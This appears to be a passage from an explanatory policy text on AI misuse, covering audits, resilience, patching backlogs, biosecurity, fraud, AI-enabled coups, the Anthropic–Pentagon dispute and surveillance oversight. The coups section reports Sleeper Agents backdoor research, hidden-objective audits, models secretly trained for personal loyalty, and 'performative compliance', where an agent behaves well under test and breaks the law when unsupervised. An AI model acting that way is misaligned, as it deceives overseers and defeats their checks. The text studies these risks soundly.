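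Under California's SB 813, a company sued over harm from its model can cite an audit by a state-credentialed organisation in its defence. The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to Mondaq. Courts already treat following an industry's normal practice in much the same way. No company can use this provision yet, because the state has not credentialed any auditors.

An audit could also hurt the company in court. The companion law, AB 1405, requires audit reports to describe how to fix any deficiencies the auditor finds. A victim's lawyer could use an old report to show that the company knew about a weakness and ignored it. This risk gives audited companies a strong reason to fix problems, but it may also lead others to avoid audits while they are voluntary. Insurers could help by offering lower premiums to developers that get audited and fix the deficiencies.

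## How can society reduce the harm when prevention fails?

Access controls, audits and liability can make misuse rarer, but some people will still get capable models and misuse them, because training keeps getting cheaper and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Society therefore also has to adapt, so that the misuse it can't prevent does less damage.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of Bernardi's group, uses the example of road safety, pointing out that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Manufacturers added seat belts, crumple zones and airbags, and governments enforced speed limits and campaigned against drink-driving, but cars did not become less powerful.

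### The adaptation cycle

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle that a society has to keep repeating. The table gives their suggestions for who would carry out each step, with an example from hacking.

| Step | Who would carry it out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess risks | Governments fund academics and auditors to measure what models can do; AI companies test models before release and report how people use them; non-profits pilot incident databases | AISI tests whether a new model can take over a simulated network |
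| Find and compare responses | Researchers model possible defences or try them out, and count the cost to useful activity; engineers invent what is missing | A research agency holds a contest for software that repairs flaws automatically |
| Act, then measure the effect | Governments, companies and infrastructure operators make the changes; governments and philanthropists pay; teachers and journalists inform the public | Hospitals install the repairs, and an agency counts how many have done so |

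The first step is harder for AI than it was for smoking because AI often contributes to harm indirectly. The victim of a phishing message, for example, rarely knows whether a machine wrote it. Societies usually stall at the last step, because the people who spot a danger often have no power over those who would have to act. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a hospital's scanner can't make the hospital replace it.

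### Finding and repairing software flaws

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a well-established routine for dealing with software flaws. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately, gives them time to write a patch, and only then publishes the details. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), finders usually publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline pressures slow maintainers, and the delay after a patch gives users time to install it.

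This routine suited a time when finding flaws took skill and patience. Anthropic has now used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, and a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026) preserves two of the May figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
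| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers are known to have patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week, while the number of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week. At that pace of patching, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if no new reports arrived. The actual situation is probably somewhat better, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release quietly, and some of the more than 3,000 reports it sent without an independent check describe flaws that don't exist.

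Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and judged 94 percent to be real. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), this share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix. The flaws also seem less serious than Anthropic's model, Claude, claimed. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Garrity works for a company that sells data on software flaws, but his comparison uses Anthropic's own records.

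Open-source maintainers are struggling with the volume of security reports. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, a representative of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's web traffic, says the project received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70. Staff had to read just over 400 reports in twelve months, which led to 43 published flaws. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source reward scheme on 1 October because so many were invalid.

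One response is to filter AI bug reports before maintainers see them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, merges duplicate reports and also writes patches. According to *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (SC Media, 2026), it had produced more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects by late June, though this is not the number maintainers had accepted.

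Another response is to pay for more engineers. Since May, Alpha-Omega, an open-source security fund, has paid for engineers to work alongside maintainers in projects such as the Linux kernel and the Rust programming language (Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* describes the role). This is probably the most useful kind of help, because someone who understands the project still has to decide whether a repair is safe.

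AI can write many of the patches for software flaws. At the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the entrants' systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. Patching is fastest where one organisation owns the code. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with its scanning tool, mainly because they could fix their own software without waiting for volunteers.

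#### Getting the patch to a hospital

A patch protects users only after they install it. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) cites a study in which organisations took 358 days to fix half of the known flaws in their third-party software components. If they fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each day, about 84 percent are still open after 90 days, when the finder may publish the details. IBM and Red Hat estimated that separately repairing 285,000 applications affected by one hypothetical flaw in a common Java component would take 5.7 million hours and cost $712.5 million, or 20 hours and $2,500 per application.

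The WannaCry attack of 2017 showed how much harm delays in installing security patches can cause. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw that March, and England's health service told hospitals to install it. WannaCry exploited the flaw 59 days after the patch's release, disrupting at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts and leading to the cancellation of an estimated 19,000 appointments.

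Hospitals and utilities need defences that work even when their machines are unpatched. They can keep medical scanners on a separate network, store backups offline and rehearse working on paper. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, engineers restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. They could not have done this on a grid without manual controls. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is spending more than $50 million on tools that would test patches on a digital copy of a hospital's equipment, so that staff need not take the real equipment out of service.

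### Detecting and slowing an engineered outbreak

Screening DNA orders may stop some attackers from making a virus. If one succeeds, the damage depends on how soon anyone notices and how easily the virus spreads.

Doctors usually discover an outbreak when enough patients are sick, and most tests look only for known diseases. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater from an airport, so it can reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. It would be most valuable against a virus that spreads for weeks before people fall ill. Its main weakness is that viral material makes up a tiny share of wastewater, so laboratories may need to sequence a lot of genetic material, at considerable cost, to notice an outbreak early. Someone also has to decide whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous.

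The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already tests volunteers among arriving air passengers, along with aircraft waste water. In the winter of 2021–22, its programme reported one coronavirus subvariant about six weeks before any other American source. Scientists were already tracking that virus, so the result shows that airports are a good place to look, but not that the programme would detect a new pathogen.

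Cleaner indoor air works against almost any airborne germ, including one nobody has identified. Buildings can bring in more fresh air, filter indoor air, or disinfect it with ultraviolet light. Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested far-UVC lamps in a room-sized chamber and reduced airborne bacteria by 98.4 percent. The light from these lamps seems to be safe for people in the room.

The effect on illness is less certain. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13 percent of susceptible children in Philadelphia-area classrooms with ultraviolet lamps caught the disease, compared with 54 percent in classrooms without them. Later school trials found much weaker effects, possibly because the children also shared buses, where the classroom lamps could not protect them.

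Stockpiles give society time to respond, provided that governments refill them. The United States handed out about 85 million high-grade masks from its stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic, and Congress never paid to replace most of them. When Covid arrived, the stockpile had about 12 million usable ones, while officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. Reusable rubber respirators would be a better purchase for essential workers because each one can replace hundreds of disposable masks.

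Governments can store vaccine against smallpox but not against a virus that doesn't exist yet, so for new viruses they need factories and trial plans ready in advance. The first thoroughly tested Covid vaccine won approval 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and CEPI, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut that time to 100 days.

### Fraud and impersonation

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, and the employee sent the criminals about $25 million in 15 transfers. The company might have prevented this with a call-back rule, which would have required the employee to confirm any unusual payment by phoning the officer on a number already on file. The same year, a Ferrari executive received a call from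 someone imitating his boss's voice and exposed the fraud by asking which book the boss had recently recommended to him.

Banks can delay suspicious payments. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold them for up to 72 hours longer than usual while they investigate. They must also refund up to £85,000 to most people tricked into transferring money to a fraudster. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to close criminals' accounts. The evidence on whether these rules prevent fraud is mixed so far. According to the industry body UK Finance, the number of such frauds fell in the first half of 2025, but the amount stolen rose by 12 percent.

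AI can also help with detection. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

#### Provenance and proof of personhood

Content provenance shows where a picture or recording came from. Under the main standard, C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed record of the file's origin and edits. If anyone later alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. The record can also help honest people show that a recording is genuine, for example when a politician dismisses it as a fake.

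A missing provenance record does not show whether a picture is genuine, because most genuine pictures have none and many websites remove them. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign of its origin. For now, these records are most useful to newsrooms, courts and insurers, which can insist on seeing the original file.

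Proof of personhood makes it harder for one person to run thousands of convincing accounts with AI. An issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them a single digital credential. Cryptography then lets them show a website that they hold one without revealing who they are, and lets the website refuse them a second account. The company World does this by scanning people's irises, and Spain's privacy regulator ordered it to stop in 2024. Governments could issue credentials from existing identity documents instead, but that would exclude people who have none. Proof of personhood makes fake accounts scarcer and more expensive, but criminals can still rent credentials from poor people, and it doesn't stop a swindler who needs only one account.

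### Should the main defences be outside the model?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks society should speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He worries that AI could escape human control, but also that power could become concentrated if a few governments or companies controlled AI for everyone's safety. Air filters and secure software avoid the second danger because nobody has to decide who deserves protection, and they also protect citizens from their own government.

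It is hard to decide which technologies are defensive. An air filter clearly is, but a program that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it first, attacker or defender. Besides defensive technology, Buterin discusses liability and, as a last resort, a temporary worldwide cut in the computing power available for AI.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society at about the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies, and that the main defences against misuse must operate downstream of the model, where its outputs are used. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or phishing, so they would rely on email filters, secure browsers and trained staff.

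The 2025 espionage campaign supports this argument, since Claude's training did not stop it. But Anthropic found the campaign by monitoring accounts, a defence outside the model that only the developer could provide. Trusted access, which limits who may use a model, doesn't depend on the model's judgement either. The argument is therefore much stronger against relying on refusals than against controlling access.

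Narayanan and Kapoor reject "nonproliferation", or attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. A follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, points out that automated tools surpassed humans at finding certain flaws years ago and that defenders made good use of them. This comparison seems too comforting, because those tools mostly reported where a program might fail, whereas GPT-6 Astra took control of a hardened simulated network from start to finish. The follow-up does accept that early access could help defenders prepare, and that the transition may be rough for schools, hospitals and power grids.

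### Attackers, defenders and numbers

The offence-defence balance describes whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one way in. If a hospital has 100 systems and each has a 1 percent chance of being open to attack, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is.

An attacker who breaks into a hospital's network still has to avoid detection. If the rest of the attack takes ten steps and the hospital has a 20 percent chance of noticing each one, the attacker has only an 11 percent chance of completing them all undetected. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, which they are not in real attacks. AI helps attackers find more ways in, but it could also raise the chance of detection by watching the network at night, when no human is on duty.

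Defenders benefit most when one repair reaches every user. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the AI model Mythos Preview, and the browser's automatic updates deliver the fixes to users. An attacker who later gets an equally good model will find fewer flaws there. At least for several years, AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in browsers and big cloud services, but help attackers more in hospitals, small utilities and software written for one customer.

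In biology the equivalent of a patch is a vaccine, which takes months at best. But the attacker has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, and can get caught doing either. Narayanan and Kapoor say that existing precautions against bioterrorism will also work when the terrorist has AI. Each precaution will, but society may also have relied on few people having the skill to attempt an attack. If AI doubles the number of capable attackers, a check that stops 90 percent of them lets twice as many through.

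### Who pays?

Everyone benefits from secure open-source software whether or not they contribute, so many users leave the cost to others. The Linux Foundation had income of $292 million in 2024, but the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers also maintain widely used programs, had only $2.4 million (Help Net Security, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, 2026). Technology companies now pay for much of the repair work. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes five industry coalitions and an American clearinghouse called Gold Eagle.

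Public spending on preparedness has been uneven. Britain's 2023 biological security strategy cited spending of about £1.5 billion a year. In 2025, by contrast, the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, and the country's civilian cybersecurity agency lost about a third of its staff. Both cuts weakened the institutions that would have to respond to a serious attack.

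Philanthropists could fill some of the gaps. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation promised a combined $25 billion for health research and AI resilience, but gave no timetable. Smaller donors can pay for early research into air cleaning or wastewater monitoring, but only governments and building owners can install these systems in every school.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a three-part federal plan that includes resilience. Congress would turn the common elements of the Californian, New York and Illinois safety laws into a national law that replaced state rules on the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. The government would also invest in biodefence, cybersecurity, infrastructure protection and rapid response.

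The third part is sensible but has no budget. It also suits OpenAI to have taxpayers buy the defences while developers keep the final decision on release. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but someone still has to pay for it. A levy on the largest developers would be fairer than making hospitals and taxpayers pay for everything, and Congress could spend the money on the organisations least able to protect themselves.

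Resilience requires coordination as well as money. Narayanan and Kapoor note that legislators, several agencies and thousands of local bodies must act together to build it, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with one order. They suspect that this difference makes restrictions look more attractive than they are.

### The first catastrophic attack

The most serious objection to adaptation is that people usually adapt after being harmed. This can work for fraud, because a society can survive many frauds and learn from them, but it might not recover from a single engineered pandemic.

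*Always Account for Adaptation*, a generally optimistic essay, recalls that few people seemed to notice the threat of Covid for weeks, but that they changed their behaviour quickly once it reached them. It concedes that adaptation could fail if a capability is secret, sudden and held by very few people. An attacker's new virus could easily be all three. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives another reason to expect less warning, because it disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

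Society can best reduce the harm by installing defences that don't depend on knowing what the attack will be. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with a new virus infects two others every five days. After 50 days, one case leads to about 1,000 new infections in the latest round. If cleaner air and respirators cut transmission by 30 percent from the start, that number is about 29. Filters in offices won't stop people from infecting their families, but even a partial reduction gives laboratories time to identify the virus and begin work on a vaccine. Offline backups and manual controls similarly limit the damage from attacks on hospitals and power grids.

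Few countries have prepared on that scale, and fitting out buildings takes years. Until they have, adaptation can't replace limits on who may use models that give real help with biological weapons. Relying mainly on adaptation is much easier to justify for fraud and most hacking, where victims can usually recover and later targets can learn from what happened to them.

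## Who stops governments and company leaders from misusing AI?

Most checks on misuse need a trustworthy authority to run them. If a president or the head of an AI company is the one misusing AI, the same checks can help them do it. A president who controls the licensing office could keep the strongest models from the opposition. A chief executive decides who counts as a vetted user and how much outside auditors may see. Keeping a dangerous model from the public also leaves it in the hands of the few people who run it.

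### How AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Their argument has four steps.

1. **Rulers have needed other people.** A coup takes soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. In August 1991 commandos of the KGB's Alpha Group would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.
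2. **AI may replace those people.** Once AI systems can fight, plan, hack and run offices as well as skilled humans, a refusal no longer stops anything.
3. **The replacements may be loyal to one person.** A head of state could openly demand that military systems obey him personally. A company leader could secretly train a model to serve him while it behaved normally in tests. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
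4. **A few people may have exclusive access.** A developer has its newest model before anyone else does. If AI speeds up AI research, that lead could grow very large, and a handful of people could set millions of copies to work on strategy and weapons design.

A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If a plot takes 50 officers and each has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 8 percent. With five officers, that chance rises to 77 percent. Real plotters choose people they trust, so the chances aren't independent, but a smaller group is still much safer for them.

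Experiments support part of the third step. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) then gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. Auditors looking for secret loyalties would probably need that access too. But a hidden trigger for bad code is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person, which nobody seems to have demonstrated.

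The second step is the most doubtful in the near term. Armies and ministries still depend on people, and if AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, legislators will have years to set limits. Rival companies and countries would also have capable AI. A commenter in an online discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups* points out another risk for plotters, who would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and then hand it over, with few humans left to control those systems.

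A few reliable AI units in the capital may be enough for a coup, so the danger could arrive well before AI has taken over most military jobs.

### Safeguards and the people who could override them

#### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should serve their users only within the law. Like a soldier who refuses an illegal order, an agent would decline an order that clearly violated the constitution or criminal law, whoever gave it. The law would place duties directly on the agents without giving them the rights of persons. In a shorter essay, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a government should verify that agents obey the law before it gives them official power.

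Such an agent would have some advantages over a human official. Nobody could threaten its pension or promise it a pardon.

Government lawyers could get around a rule that AI agents must refuse illegal orders. In 2002 the US Justice Department secretly advised that waterboarding was legal, and the CIA relied on that advice. An agent that accepted the government's reading of the law would have complied. If it relied on its own reading instead, it would be overruling elected officials, which many people would reasonably find alarming. It could refuse only clearly illegal orders and refer the rest to a court, but a careful ruler would then avoid giving clearly illegal orders. For example, Hitler's government gained the power to make laws without parliament through a statute that the German parliament passed in 1933.

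Engineers could also override the agent, since anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it. And the original training may not have worked. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal side of the proposal is workable but warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it when supervision weakens.

#### Published rules for model behaviour

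A developer can publish the rules it trains a model to follow, so that outsiders can test whether the model follows them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids the model to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. But Anthropic can rewrite the document, and it acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Those could easily include the models that someone trying to seize power would most want.

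Publishing a chatbot's instructions makes quiet changes to them easier to notice. In May 2025 someone at xAI altered the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, which began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company called the change unauthorised and put Grok's instructions online. That lets outsiders check the instructions, but not what the company trained into the model.

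#### Shared control

Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces should buy their AI from several suppliers. A company could similarly require several people to approve any change to its strongest model.

These arrangements work only if the people sharing control can really say no. Two American officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile, but neither may veto a valid order from the president. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The staff won because the company couldn't function without them, and AI could take away that advantage.

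#### Logs open to courts and legislatures

A government could record every instruction it gives an AI agent and let judges and legislators read the records. This would help most against officials who expect to lose office. But a ruler could classify the records or have them erased. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations against the advice of White House lawyers. Copies held by a court would be harder to destroy, and missing entries would at least be evidence that something had happened.

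Releasing a model's weights openly would prevent anyone from having exclusive access to it, but would also make it available to criminals. Whistleblowers can expose a plot if it involves enough people for one of them to object.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The remaining safeguard is a contract that limits what police or soldiers may do with a model. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, showed what a government can do to a supplier that insists on such limits.

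The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

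On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

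#### Each side's case

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that existing surveillance law was written without AI in mind. American agencies can already buy commercial data, such as location records from phone apps, that they would often need a warrant to demand. An AI system could read such records for millions of people, which few analysts have time to do. A promise to stay within the law might therefore allow much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

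The department's main argument was that an elected government should decide how to defend the country, and that a supplier should have no veto. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, also raised the practical concern on CNBC in November that many companies in its supply chain develop weapons and can't depend on a model whose terms forbid that.

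The argument about democracy is serious. Anthropic's two limits may be wise, but the same power would let another company's leader withhold AI from an army for selfish or partisan reasons. Still, the argument doesn't justify the penalty. The department could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered to help it switch.

#### The court rulings

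Hegseth made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. The table is based on National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) and the district court's order.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk, under the law at issue | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
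| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes; enforcing contract terms in good faith is not sabotage | No; what matters is what the supplier does to the product |
| Did the department punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes, in violation of the First Amendment | No |
| Result | For Anthropic: the designation and the wider ban on doing business with it were unlawful | For the department: it may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department |

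In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic. She noted in her order that the department kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger. The department had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The appeals court split two to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would train Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

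The majority's worry resembles Davidson and colleagues' concern about hidden loyalties, because in both cases a developer trains its own preferences into a system that a government relies on. But Anthropic had announced its restrictions and argued about them for months. A court that treats announced restrictions like hidden loyalties gives developers less reason to be open.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the judges to agree to a rehearing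 because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The judges had not announced a decision by late November. Until they do, both rulings stand, and civilian agencies may still use Claude.

#### What the contract could prevent

Even before the dispute, the contract was a weak check on misuse. Anthropic could not see how the department used its government models or block forbidden uses, so it had to rely on the department to keep its word. The models recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not read the scores. The department could also switch to another developer, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

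Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Since 2012 the department's policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can change it. An act of Congress would cover every supplier and be much harder to undo. It would also answer the department's objection, because elected representatives would set the limit.

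Courts may be slow to help in wartime. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the ban, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The military had reportedly kept using Claude in that conflict, the war with Iran.

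### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some people think governments will need far more power over their citizens to survive advanced technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines this idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but one may be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For example, he asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.

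Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless societies leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no effective authority stands above states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly harmed them too.

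Bostrom thinks a society would need extremely effective preventive policing (stopping people before they act) to protect itself from a weapon that any individual could make. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, that is about 8,000 people worldwide. Police who stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight.

Bostrom therefore imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, it would cost about 1 percent of world output. Bostrom is asking what it would take to survive if the hypothesis were true. He doesn't claim that it is true or that anyone should build such a system now.

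Constant surveillance of everyone is necessary only if people can build a weapon without anything scarce. Someone building a virus still needs DNA, and screening DNA orders intrudes on far fewer people than watching everyone. If benchtop DNA machines let more people avoid that screening, Bostrom's argument for such surveillance will become more relevant to biology.

#### The danger of the watchers

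Critics reply that such policing would create the kind of power it is meant to guard against. Whoever controlled the surveillance system could find every journalist's source and every officer who was thinking of refusing an order. AI could do this work without human informants. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and nearly twice as many informants to watch 16 million people, and the regime still fell.

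Some evidence from China suggests that facial recognition helps governments suppress protests. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that fewer protests then occurred when the weather was favourable for them.

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could entrench a tyrant, so the disagreement is largely about probabilities. If the chance of someone capturing the system is 1 percent a year, it is about 40 percent over 50 years. That risk might be worth accepting if the alternative were near-certain destruction, but not if less drastic measures could remove most of the danger. Nobody can estimate either risk well. Tyranny would also be hard to reverse, since the tyrant would use the system to find anyone trying to reverse it.

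Narrower searches are a possible compromise. A sniffer dog, for example, shows whether a suitcase contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. Andrew Trask and colleagues (2020) describe how cryptography could let an authority learn the answer to one agreed question while the rest of the data stays hidden. That limits what officials can see, but a ruler could still change the question.

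### What oversight of surveillance has achieved

The United States has tried both mass surveillance and formal oversight of it. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency collected Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long. Officials said the NSA's programmes had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots.

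The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined the classified evidence on the telephone programme. In January 2014 it reported finding no counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference. In 2015 Congress replaced the programme with one in which the telephone companies kept the records until the NSA asked for them. The new programme cost about $100 million over four years, and only two of the intelligence reports it produced gave the FBI information it didn't already have.

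The board was much more positive about a different programme, which collects the messages of particular foreigners abroad. In about 30 of the cases it reviewed, the authorities first learned of a terrorist or plot through this programme.

This is evidence against watching everyone, but it doesn't refute Bostrom, because the NSA had lists of calls, whereas his panopticon would have continuous video and AI to interpret it. The evidence does suggest that a government should have to show what mass collection adds to targeted surveillance, and that outsiders with security clearances should check the claim.

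#### When the rules failed

Oversight of the NSA failed for years before Snowden's leak. From 2006 a secret court allowed the agency to search the telephone records only for numbers it had reason to link to terrorism. In early 2009 the government admitted that the agency had been checking new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. The judges found out because the government told them, and the public did not find out until after the leak.

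Some later reforms did work. The FBI is allowed to search the messages collected under the foreign programme for information about Americans. A court opinion released in 2023 described improper searches for racial-justice protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. After the FBI required more approvals and changed its software so that searches no longer included these messages by default, its annual searches for Americans fell from nearly 3 million to about 57,000 in two years.

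In 2004, officials restrained President George W. Bush after legal procedures had failed to. He had authorised surveillance without warrants after the attacks of September 2001, despite a 1978 law that required them. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign over part of the programme, and Bush changed it. Davidson and colleagues fear losing this kind of resistance. An AI system that did the work of government lawyers or analysts would refuse only if it were built to, and a president who disliked its refusals could look for a different system.

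A government can also fire its overseers. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the oversight board, leaving it without the quorum it needs to issue reports. Congress could try to protect the members from dismissal, although the Supreme Court has narrowed its power to do so. Congress could also set expiry dates for the government's powers to use AI for surveillance or policing. Those powers would then lapse even if every overseer had been fired, unless a majority voted to keep them. The legal authority that the NSA had used to collect telephone records lapsed in March 2020 because Congress didn't renew it.

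## What can citizens, professions and civil society do?

Citizens, professionals and campaigners can press for better rules, refuse to do dangerous work, or expose abuse. These efforts mainly affect whether the public accepts a rule and whether anyone notices when a powerful organisation breaks it. They seldom directly stop someone determined to misuse AI.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who study a question together and recommend what the authorities should do. The lottery makes it hard for a party or company to fill the assembly with its supporters. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how one worked in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025.

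1. The national statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to give up four days.
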